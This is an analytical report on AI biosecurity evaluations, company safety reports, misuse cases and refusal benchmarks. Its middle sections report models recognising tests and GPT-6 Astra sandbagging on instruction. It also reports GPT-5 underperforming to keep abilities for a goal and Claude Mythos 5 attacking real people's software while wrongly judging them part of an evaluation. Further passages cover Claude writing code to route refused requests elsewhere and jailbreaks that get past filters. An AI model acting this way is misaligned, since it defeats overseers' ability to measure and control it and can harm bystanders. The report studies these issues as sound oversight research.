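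Reed and colleagues found that the companies had at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria, and fully met eight, when they judged each criterion by the best example in any of the reports. No single test met nearly as many. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for its test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's was 5 of 19.

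| Information in the report | o3 | Claude 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores on the Virology Capabilities Test | Yes | Yes | No |
| Confidence intervals for that test | No | No | Yes |
| An example question from any test | No | No | No |
| Full details of elicitation | No | No | No |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | No | No | No |

Google DeepMind's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts, the new model was ahead on three of the six tests and plausibly level on the others. The comparison was not entirely fair because the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. Still, readers of the report would have learned that the model had improved, but not that it was now roughly as good as experts.

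The version of the virology test that OpenAI used hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1, from anyone reading OpenAI's figures. It had one correct choice per question, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio later tested them on its recommended version, which requires selecting every true statement, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI could not have followed that recommendation, because SecureBio published it after the o3 report came out.

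Anthropic's report included results from a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, but no example question. Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or the ability to plan. Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one question with the dangerous parts removed, as OpenAI had done for an earlier study.

The missing details about elicitation matter most when a company cites low scores as evidence that a model is safe. It would also help to know in advance what evidence would raise the risk rating. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted companies to explain how they would combine several results. Without that explanation, a company can interpret almost any set of scores as support for the conclusion it prefers.

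The audit covered only three reports, and other reasonable graders might have disagreed with some of its judgments. The audit probably makes the industry look better than it was, because these reports were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading models, or wrote too little about biology to grade.

### Changes since 2025

OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Astra fills several of these gaps. For its tests of High capability, OpenAI gives the number of questions, the scoring method, the human comparison and the threshold. It also uses SecureBio's preferred format for the virology test. Reed and colleagues had suggested that OpenAI share its internal thresholds more publicly, and it now does so for each test.

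OpenAI still gives little detail about elicitation. It mentions "a variety of elicitation methods" but does not list the prompts and settings for each biology test. It also doesn't explain how it combines the test results, so readers don't know whether it would have treated GPT-6 Astra as High if the model had passed two of the four High-level tests instead of three.

OpenAI now lists later corrections to its report by date. On 9 September 2026, six days after releasing the model, it added a warning that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable. On 22 September it corrected health scores from a misconfigured test. Keeping a public record of changes is good practice, but people who read the report on launch day had already formed a view from the earlier text.

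Companies' evaluation results are hard to compare even when each company reports carefully. According to the NTI working group's plan (NTI, 2026), an evaluation tests a whole system, including the prompts, settings, tools and safeguards around the model, and the result also depends on the procedure and the evaluator's access. Two companies can therefore publish different scores on the same benchmark even if their models are equally capable. A shared reporting format would at least let readers see which of these conditions differed.

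Versions for trusted customers also make published results harder to interpret. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Biology Research programme lets vetted organisations get help with some sensitive biology that the company blocks for the public, though it still monitors these users and blocks the most dangerous requests. The public version's refusal rate therefore doesn't show what a vetted researcher, or someone who has taken over a vetted account, could get. A helpful-only score roughly indicates the most that any version could do, but it overstates what the trusted version provides. The clearest solution would be for developers to report separate results for every version available outside the company.

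### How much to disclose

Brundage (2026) argues that AI systems receive less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains. McCaslin and colleagues give examples of what can happen when companies control the evidence about their own products. Volkswagen manipulated emissions tests, and Merck obscured data about the heart risks of its painkiller Vioxx for five years. These cases show why a company's own assurance is not enough when a lot of money depends on it, but because they are famous scandals, they don't show how often companies mislead the public.

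Publishing more also helps people who trust the company. Other scientists can find mistakes in a test, and governments get more time to prepare for what a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues consider this especially important for open-weight models.

But some details could help an attacker. A test question may contain hazardous information, and a good answer may contain more. Even a general result can draw attention to a model's most dangerous ability. OpenAI therefore withheld three threat scenarios that it used to check GPT-6 Astra's safeguards, each with a different pathogen and type of attacker. It also published only a summary of the internal safeguards report that its leadership used in deciding to release the model. Keeping the scenarios private is clearly right, but it means the public cannot examine some of the most important evidence behind the decision.

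According to UK AISI, the Canadian AI Safety Institute argues for maximum transparency with selective exceptions. Evaluators would explain the purpose and methods of a test but withhold hazardous datasets and details of successful jailbreaks. Government institutes have not settled exactly what to share. UK AISI calls this an open question in a summary of a discussion among evaluators, though it expects less tension over harmless abilities.

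Much of the information that readers need is safe to publish. An attacker gains nothing from knowing how many questions a test had, who the human experts were, how long the evaluator had access or who paid for the work. The reports from spring 2025 left out some of this information, and security concerns don't account for the omission. Whether to publish elicitation methods is harder to decide, because a method that brings out a model's full ability in a test might do the same for an attacker. The method may also be a commercial secret, but that is a much weaker reason to keep it from the public.

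If details really are dangerous, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government institute, and publish a statement from that body. This is a good compromise if the body is free to publish a negative verdict. Under terms like METR's, a developer could block a verdict that relied on confidential information, and the public might never learn that the verdict existed. The developer and the independent body would need to agree before the test that the verdict will be published whatever it is, even if the reasons stay secret. OpenAI showed its three threat scenarios to what it called "select trusted third parties", but did not name them or report their conclusions.

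## Why a test can understate what a model can do

OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra warns that its capability tests "represent a lower bound on potential capabilities". A model that fails a test might succeed with better prompts, more time or different software. OpenAI says further training could also reveal more capability, and it applies the warning to its outside partners' tests as well as its own.

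The same report calls the score that counts refusals as correct a "conservative upper bound". But the model's true ability could lie outside the range between the two figures. The upper figure is the most the model could have scored in OpenAI's set-up, and a better set-up might raise it. The lower figure can be too high if the model remembered a leaked answer.

### Prompts, tools and time

Most misleadingly low scores have ordinary causes. A model can lose marks because the prompt omits a requirement, as may have happened when Zhang and colleagues accidentally left out part of the instructions for one of their virology tests. Scores also depend on how much the model reasons. In an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI measured safety at the models' lowest reasoning settings, because most use happens there. This is a sensible way to find out how a model behaves with ordinary users, but a test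 of biological ability at those settings could miss much of what the model can do for a user willing to wait for more reasoning.

Tools can also change a score. Codex is OpenAI's software for running a model as an agent, which can work with files, run code and check the results. SecureBio found that without Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test, 60% on a similar test of molecular biology and 68% on World Class Bio. SecureBio's summary does not give a matching set of scores with Codex. But its headline score for World Class Bio is also 68%, and the chart beside it highlights a run with Codex. If the headline score comes from that run, Codex made almost no difference on that test, which would make sense for a test of knowledge.

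Tools matter much more when the task is to do something rather than describe it. A model without access to protein-design software can describe how to use it but can't produce a design. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* highlights the institute's finding that agents with tools such as search and code execution are increasingly useful for parts of biological design and can automate some of them.

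Developers know that the set-up affects results. When OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol, it included a guide to setting up Codex for outside assessors. For its hardest tests, *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports the success rate of whichever agent software works best. This is a good way to estimate danger, since attackers will also use whatever works best, but picking the highest of several noisy results exaggerates the true rate a little.

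A model may fail a test only because it runs out of time. In one of OpenAI's hacking tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked a web browser with almost no human input. It took 29 hours to break into a version that lacked some of the usual protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. An evaluator who had stopped after a day would have recorded a failure. Time limits also affect biology tests. GPT-6 Astra was the first model to generate viable protein structures within the time and computing limits of SecureBio's design task, but the task doesn't show what earlier models would have done with a week.

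The number of attempts matters too. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra ten long hacking scenarios, and the model succeeded at least once in nine of them, with an average success rate of 59%. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded at least once in six, with an average of 27%. A hacker usually knows immediately which attempt worked, so the number of scenarios solved at least once is the better guide to what an attacker could achieve. Someone following a model's advice on biology may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether it was right, so the average is often more relevant for that kind of advice.

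The effect of further training is harder to test before a release. Someone has to collect suitable examples, pay for the computing and then test the result. An evaluator who has a checkpoint for a week or two has little time for this, while people who download an open-weight model have no deadline.

### Gains after release

After a model comes out, people keep finding better prompts, writing better agent software and connecting the model to new tools, so they may be able to do more with it even if its parameters never change. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added a section on "dots" to the safety report. Dots are always-on agents that run on the same model. An evaluator who had tested the model only on short tasks would not have known what it could do as an agent that runs continuously, though the new section is no evidence that the model had become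 better at biology.

A model can also change while keeping the same name. When OpenAI released new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and a smaller model in August, the July versions remained in use in Codex and another product, and OpenAI had to tell them apart by month. A test score from June might not describe the version a customer was using by August.

Versions of the same model can differ greatly in capability. UK AISI tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated computer networks, then tested a newer version a month after the launch. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version broke through both networks, including the harder one in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had completed before. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, an online commentary, also describes a substantial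 gap between the version AISI first reviewed and the final one. Both accounts are about hacking, and the improvement may have come entirely from changes to the model. Even so, someone who knew only the first result for "Mythos Preview" would have underestimated what was later available under that name.

It is therefore best to treat a pre-release score as specific to the date, model version and set-up of the test. Retesting an older model with the newest tools helps separate the tools' effect from the model's. Irregular found that GPT-5.5 could also identify the most severe flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had found. The newer model had not introduced that danger, although a comparison with GPT-5.5's older scores alone might have suggested that it had.

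### When a model recognises a test

Evaluators can distort a result by using weak prompts or short runs, but a model's own behaviour can distort it too. In 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was far better than earlier models at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains that researchers then had trouble telling whether the model generally behaved well or did so only when it suspected that someone was watching.

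Such suspicions are now very common in tests of alignment, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Apollo Research's figure for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI published, was 50.6% at maximum reasoning effort. Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, which *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) examines in detail.

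| Model | Setting | What the evaluator counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | UK AISI's tests | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic's automated audits | Awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice | 43% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage, maximum effort | Expressed awareness of a test in its reasoning | 50.6% |
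| GPT-6 Astra | The same tests, lower effort | The same | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | The same tests, lower effort | The same | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Showed awareness of a test in its reasoning | 9.6% |

The table does not show that Mythos 5.2 recognises tests more often than GPT-6 Astra, because the evaluators used different tests and counted different things. Considering that a task might be a test is much weaker than acting on that suspicion. The comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 is fairer, since both models ran at the same effort, and it shows a clear increase. OpenAI saw a similar rise in its simulated coding work, though the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was only 2.8%. In the real work that OpenAI simulated, the rate was 0.76%, so models occasionally suspect a test when there isn't one.

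Most of these figures depend on what a model writes while it reasons, and a model may recognise a test without writing that it has. GPT-6 Astra needs to write much less than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI estimated that, without written reasoning, Astra could solve about half of the competition maths problems that take people 31 minutes, while Sol could solve about half of those that take people under 4 minutes. The institute warned that earlier exposure to the problems might have inflated Astra's result. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored are weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment the possibility that evaluation awareness is "more prevalent than we believe".

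Anthropic got its 43% figure by examining the model's internal activity, so the figure doesn't rely on the model's written reasoning. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour. This omission is serious because the audits would be badly misleading if awareness stopped the model from doing something dangerous, though they would still be useful if it only made the model slightly more polite.

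How much it matters that a model knows it is being tested depends on what the test measures. A test of behaviour is meant to measure what a model chooses to do, such as whether it deceives a user. If the model chooses differently when it suspects a test, the result is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. A test of ability is meant to measure what a model can do. A list of virology questions is obviously an exam, but knowing that doesn't prevent a model from answering them. Awareness makes the score too low only if the model also holds back.

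Most of the biology tests that developers compare with their thresholds measure ability, so a model's awareness that it is being tested is not enough reason to distrust them. Tests of refusals, such as SecureBio's BioTIER, measure behaviour instead. If a model refused dangerous requests more readily when it suspected it was being tested, it would look safer than it was.

Models can also be wrong about being in a test. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had no connection to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reran the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the evaluation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.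 Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model has written that its surroundings are simulated. Otherwise, evaluators could dismiss the behaviour they are testing for.

### Deliberate underperformance

For a test of ability, the greater worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform when told to, scoring 68.9% instead of 84.8% on questions about dangerous knowledge. The company also found that it would probably not reliably catch covert underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains that its evidence about evading monitors comes largely from tests in which the company pushed the model to evade them. Such tests show that the model can hold back, but they don't show that it tends to do so.

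No published biology test appears to have found a model deliberately underperforming without being prompted to. In the closest case, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reported in 2025 that GPT-5 underperformed in some tests to avoid losing abilities it needed for a long-term goal. The goals in the model's standing instructions significantly affected how deceptive it was. Those tests therefore gave GPT-5 a reason to do badly that an ordinary biology exam doesn't. A model that expected a high biology score to bring tighter restrictions might have a similar reason, but that is speculation.

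The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring. It would be more so if evaluators had a dependable way to notice them.

### What a low score is worth

A low score is still evidence, and it is stronger evidence the further the score falls below the threshold and the harder the evaluator tried to raise it. In OpenAI's test of cell entry, GPT-6 Astra fell so far short that a somewhat better prompt is unlikely to close the gap. In the virus-shell test, it was only 0.072 below the threshold, and better tools or further training might close that gap. For this result, the ordinary causes of underperformance therefore seem a bigger concern than sandbagging.

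The possibility of sandbagging makes narrow margins even less informative. The drop OpenAI produced by instructing a model to underperform was about 16 points. A drop of that size would have put GPT-6 Astra's basic score on the unpublished laboratory protocols below the High threshold, though its score on the virology test would still have been well above. The tests differ, and a model that held back might lower its score by more or less than 16 points. But a developer that relies on a score just below a threshold is assuming that the test barely understated what the model can do.

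Testing a helpful-only version is the best check on whether refusals lowered a model's score. GPT-6 Astra's helpful-only version did slightly better than the ordinary one in the cell-entry test (0.45 to 0.42) and in the test on the evolution of bacterial viruses (an error score of 12.58 to 13.13, where lower is better). It did slightly worse on the human protein. None of these differences came close to changing the result. Both versions scored zero on the retired protein-binding test, so trained refusals are unlikely to explain that score. A helpful-only version still needs good prompts and tools, though, and it may still hold back for reasons other than refusals.

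Repeated runs reduce the chance that bad luck hides an ability. If a model has a 30% chance of completing a task, a single attempt will miss that ability 70% of the time, while ten attempts will all fail only about 3% of the time. Yet ten failures are still compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. That is too high to ignore for a dangerous task, so evaluators need many more attempts to rule out occasional success. Repetition cannot correct for a weak prompt or a missing tool, because the same fault lowers the score every time, and more runs only give a more precise estimate of a score that is too low.

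Comparing a model's results on related tests can reveal faults that repeating a single test cannot. GPT-6 Astra, for example, matched its predecessor on the virus-shell test but dropped to zero on protein binding. Evaluators can't tell from an isolated drop like this whether the software, the model's training or deliberate underperformance caused it, but it gives them a reason to read the transcripts. Comparing tests from different organisations works best because those tests are less likely to share a fault.

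Evaluators can also compare a test with real use. UK AISI took summaries of anonymised coding tasks that its staff had given to Claude and ran them through its test software. This helped it find out whether the task itself or something artificial in the test made models suspicious. OpenAI's simulation used 54,218 real tasks from inside the company. A separate model, asked to pick the real record from each pair, chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time; perfect imitation would have given 50%. After OpenAI excluded cases in which GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.6 Sol had shown awareness of a test, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, so visible awareness did not explain its better behaviour.

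A comparison of this kind for biological ability would set a model's test scores beside what scientists later achieved with it. OpenAI's laboratory results on protein design, which followed the score of zero on protein binding, are an early example. Outside evaluators can follow published research, but unpublished successes may be visible only in the developer's usage records. The comparison also comes after release, too late to correct the score that supported the release decision. Evaluators can still use it to find which of their tests have been giving low scores to capable models, and replace those tests before the next checkpoint.

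## Signs of misuse after release

After release, a developer can see what people ask its model to do instead of having to guess. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. AI companies had already published reports on hacking, scams and propaganda, but to Anthropic's knowledge, no private company had published such evidence about biology before.

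### Anthropic's five cases

Anthropic withheld the researchers' names, institutions and countries. It described them as working scientists and did not say that they intended harm.

| Research | What Claude did | Effect of Anthropic's filters |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that could make a mosquito-borne virus more harmful | Edited research documents | Blocked an earlier request for help with a grant application |
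| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped plan studies and analyse data | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | None |
| Venom molecules, with painkillers as one aim | Helped build a catalogue and software to improve the molecules | Very little |
| Redesigned toxins for a national research programme | Helped with the research and with progress reports | Very little |

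Anthropic gives the most detail about how it noticed the mosquito-borne virus case. In May 2026, a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. The filter blocked every exchange, but the combination of subject and institution worried Anthropic enough to investigate further.

Anthropic found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where it does not offer Claude. The platform hid its users' locations and reached Claude through a service that does not retain the content of conversations. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work through other accounts, which is presumably how Anthropic learned so much about them. They had arranged for another company's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse.

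Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that hid users' locations, and informed government authorities and the other AI companies affected. The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for sending sensitive requests to other models, because the developers had described the job as a way to reduce excessive refusals. The virus research also continued, and Anthropic inferred from the documents Claude edited that the research had gone beyond a funding proposal.

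In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters on Anthropic's stronger models block this kind of work, so all of it took place on Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these models gave mostly clerical help and limited uplift. That is plausible, but nobody could compare the researcher's progress with what it would have been without Claude. Labels on the data suggested the research group probably had samples of the virus.

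The filters hardly affected the other three cases because Anthropic had designed them to stop novices from recreating known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The researchers in these cases were doing advanced work with plausible medical uses. However, the toxin researcher asked Claude to describe some of the agents vaguely in progress reports, which is harder to explain.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, wrote that the company had "voluntarily blocked five concerning chats". The filters did stop the original grant application, but in the other four cases Claude gave at least some help before Anthropic banned the accounts.

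None of the five cases involved Fable or Mythos, Anthropic's most capable families of models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift. How much the models helped in the five cases is therefore a poor guide to how much the strongest models could help if their safeguards failed.

### Weapons work or ordinary science

In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes two former US officials who read the report before its release and found it alarming. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence programmes at the Pentagon, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using advanced AI. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, considered them real-world evidence that bad actors were covertly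 trying to use AI to build dangerous pathogens.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, was much more cautious. He told Gounder that nobody could tell from the report how, if at all, the research was related to a weapons programme. Armed forces study infectious diseases to protect their own troops, and the viruses in the report already threaten public health. To judge the purpose of the work, he would want to know about the researchers' publications, institutions and funding, and whether other evidence showed that the country had an active weapons programme.

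The researchers' efforts to hide are also ambiguous. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that scientists might simply want the best tools for their careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder not to name them, thought the cases could involve legitimate researchers getting round a regional block to use what their American and European colleagues already had.

Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the mosquito-borne virus research into a weapon. Weber assumes an answer to that question. But the research could be dangerous even if everyone involved had good intentions, because an accident with an enhanced virus could start an outbreak.

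Anthropic took the cases as evidence that state-linked researchers routinely evade its controls to get help with dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. It concluded that they were not evidence of imminent biological threats made worse by Claude.

### What the cases add to tests, and what they leave out

Before a release, evaluators have to imagine who might misuse a model, and many of their tests concern novices. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that national security experts in a recent survey saw AI's main threat as the help it could give less-skilled actors and states. The people in Anthropic's cases, however, were trained scientists, and some probably already had the laboratory and materials that a novice would lack. They resemble the well-funded expert team in Anthropic's higher threshold more than the novice in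 OpenAI's definition of High capability.

They also used Claude to draft grant applications, organise data and edit research documents, tasks that biology exams barely cover. Such work takes up much of a scientist's time but rarely requires dangerous knowledge, so a filter that looks for hazardous content may miss it. A model could therefore speed up a dangerous project without giving any answer that a test would count as hazardous.

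After being refused, the bird flu researcher used weaker models, and the platform's operator came back with new identities and sent some requests to another company. A pre-release test of a single model cannot measure these workarounds. If a model refuses 95% of dangerous requests but an equally useful competitor refuses only 30%, the stricter model protects the public much less than its score suggests.

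The published cases do not show how common such behaviour is. Anthropic chose the five as illustrations, so they are not a count of what it found. Nobody knows how many similar cases it missed, and it could have published the same five whether it detects half of all cases or one in twenty.

In one broader search, Anthropic examined 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. McPhillips's *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* wrongly describes them all as potentially concerning. Anthropic did not publish how many had notable potential for misuse, so the search doesn't provide a rate even for this group.

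The way Anthropic finds cases also skews the sample. Its filters flag requests for the material they were built to block, so the company is less likely to notice research that the filters allow. It banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for using Claude from countries where it isn't available. A scientist doing the same work in a permitted country wouldn't have broken that rule and might never have attracted attention. The five cases therefore can't show whether dangerous research is more common in blocked countries than elsewhere.

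Investigators can't review all use of closed models either, because some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the provider does not keep their conversations. These customers may have good reasons, such as protecting patients' records. But the scientists on the banned platform continued to reach Claude through partners with these agreements.

Outsiders currently have to rely on Anthropic's own account for nearly everything in the five cases. The company also has an interest in how people read the cases, because it uses them to argue for keeping more data and for limiting advanced biology help to trusted users. In its favour, it published several embarrassing details, including the operator's quick return and Claude's part in building the system for sending requests elsewhere. A company that only wanted to advertise its safeguards would probably have left these out. An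 independent check, of the kind McCaslin and colleagues recommend for dangerous test details, would strengthen Anthropic's account.

### What is known about ChatGPT

The nearest equivalent for OpenAI is a July 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. According to Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons. The company banned the users but did not inform the authorities.

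The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that OpenAI flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in the summer of 2025 and lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers after the release. The lower rating may have been justified, for instance by new test results, but if the account is right, OpenAI lowered it while real use was giving its staff reasons to worry.

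"Hundreds" is at least a rough number, which the Anthropic cases lack, but it is hard to interpret. Pearl places the questions in the summer of 2025, while The Decoder places them over the whole period since then, so the monthly rate is unclear. The published accounts also don't establish how many of the ChatGPT users meant harm. Some may have been testing the system or may only have been curious. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) raises a similar doubt about requests to other companies' chatbots, which may have come from people testing the systems.

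OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* says that automated monitors block suspicious answers and start a review, with human reviewers stepping in when necessary. The company may suspend the user's account and, in egregious cases, notify the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says that the test for notifying the police is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", which the company applies flexibly because people don't always mention a target or a date.

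This test makes sense for someone about to attack a school. It works less well as an early warning of biological misuse, because a person months away from being able to make anything poses no imminent risk. By the time the danger is imminent, most of the lead time has gone. Reporting every alarming question would expose many harmless users to investigation and send the police too many useless reports. OpenAI could instead publish regular totals of the accounts it bans for dangerous biology and the cases it refers to the authorities. These totals would identify nobody, and a sudden rise would be informative even if most of the users were harmless.

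OpenAI already publishes detailed accounts of other kinds of misuse. Its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes separately what the operators did with AI, what they did without it and how much effect the campaign had. This format would also suit biology, because evidence that someone used AI doesn't show that AI made the difference. Pearl gives the example of members of Boko Haram, who reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping and then used them in an attack. He points out that a decent book on motocross would probably have helped them as well.

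Even if a company disclosed everything it saw, the picture would be incomplete. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly seem to use several AI models. Each developer may then see only a few unremarkable requests, even if the requests would be worrying when combined. Anthropic's decision to share its findings with the other affected companies is therefore valuable, apart from what the public learns.

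### How well released models refuse

Outside evaluators cannot read users' conversations, but they can ask a public model dangerous questions and see whether it refuses. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports the results of such a test on 52 models from ten major developers. Fifteen specialists wrote the test's 542 prompts and checked them in three rounds.

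The prompts fall into three groups. A model should refuse 249 of them whoever is asking, because they concern the most dangerous information. It should refuse another 149 when they come from the general public, but could answer them for verified researchers. It should always answer the remaining 144, which are harmless, although some are close to a dangerous subject. Without the harmless prompts, a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

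Refusal rates on the 398 prompts that models should refuse ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the most permissive models were old or small, so some may have contained little dangerous knowledge. High capability doesn't guarantee strong safeguards, however. GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 66% of the high-risk prompts, and no open-weight model refused even half of them.

Almost every model answered nearly all the harmless prompts, and the lowest-scoring model answered 75%. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio therefore thinks developers could reduce the conflict between safety and usefulness by drawing a more precise line between harmless and dangerous prompts. This seems right for the questions in the test, but Anthropic's cases show that it won't always be enough. A request to help write a grant application can be legitimate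 or dangerous depending on who is asking and why, which developers can't determine from a more precise definition of hazardous biology.

BioTIER scores can also change after a release. Over about three months, Google added a layer of refusals for API users of Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the model's refusal score rose by almost 30%. It still answered the harmless prompts as well as before. GPT-5.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.20 refused less than at the start, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly changed. A pre-release result for safeguards can therefore go out of date within weeks, even if the model's ability stays the same. SecureBio updates a public tracker for this reason.

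A model with a high refusal score may still be insecure. One that refused 90% of the 398 prompts would still answer about 40 of them. BioTIER also doesn't yet cover languages other than English, measure how useful the answers are or test resistance to jailbreaks. CybersecAsia mentions research in which determined users got past the filters of major chatbots in about five turns of conversation. The UK AI Security Institute found ways to bypass the safeguards of every system it tested.

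### Open-weight models and the signs that remain

A developer can monitor conversations only if they pass through computers it controls. An open-weight model can run on a user's own machine, where the developer can't see what the user asks or cut off access. Users can also alter the model so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Some people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which could in principle monitor them, but someone who intends misuse and has a powerful enough computer can avoid those companies.

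In an investigation of conventional weapons, Anthropic found that a researcher in China was using Claude to build software for attacking air defences and had connected the software to another model on an internal network. Anthropic could see that the other model existed, but presumably not what the researcher asked it. If the researcher had used only the internal model, Anthropic would have seen none of this work.

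Company reports of misuse become harder to interpret as open-weight models improve, because nobody can monitor how people use them. SecureBio estimates that these models trail closed ones by only about four months. If Anthropic and OpenAI found fewer dangerous requests next year, their reports would not show whether people had stopped trying or had moved to open-weight models.

Outsiders would then have to rely on what people do away from the model. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies for reducing the risk of such weapons. One of the report's themes is that technology companies need help from governments, scientists and health authorities, who may also notice things that no AI company can.

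An order for synthetic DNA is probably the most useful of these signs, because a supplier can check what the customer wants without knowing which model, if any, the customer used. It also shows that someone has gone beyond asking questions. But some biological threats don't require a DNA order, and suppliers can raise an alarm only if they screen their orders. In the summer of 2026, AI industry leaders were still urging the US Congress to make screening compulsory. SecureBio's results for GPT-6.2 Astra without its biological safeguards suggest that AI could also weaken screening. An open-weight model with similar ability could help a customer evade screening without leaving any record for its developer to find.

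Purchases of laboratory equipment are less informative because schools, companies and hospitals buy the same things. Anthropic had this difficulty with a Russian operation that was trying to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. Each request for a price or a supplier looked mundane, and the purpose became clear only when investigators considered the requests together. An equipment seller usually sees a single order, so it would have even less evidence. For a state programme, the evidence Koblentz wanted, such as funding and publications, might reveal more than purchases.

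Police cases can provide much better evidence about a particular person. If investigators seize a computer, they may find conversations with an open-weight model, which its developer could never see, along with whatever the person bought or made. This could establish both the person's intent and how AI helped. But the police usually need another reason to suspect someone first, such as a tip from a relative or a strange purchase, and by then the person may have been working for months.

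## How companies and governments have responded to warnings

The clearest responses to warnings about biology so far came in 2025, when AI developers strengthened their safeguards because of test results alone. In 2026, the warnings that drew the biggest responses were about hacking, and one led to the first US export controls on specific AI models. Hacking differs from biology in important ways, but these episodes are the closest observed examples of how companies and officials behave when a model alarms them.

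### Precautions in biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections than any of its earlier models, because test results had left the company unsure whether the model could meaningfully help someone build a weapon. The public learned of the test results and the protections on the same day.

Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had reached the capability threshold that required the protections, but its policy at the time also required them for any model that the company could not show to be far enough below that threshold. When Anthropic launched its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged that the model did not need the protections but warned that its successors might. The early warning let the company build and test the protections before a release depended on them.

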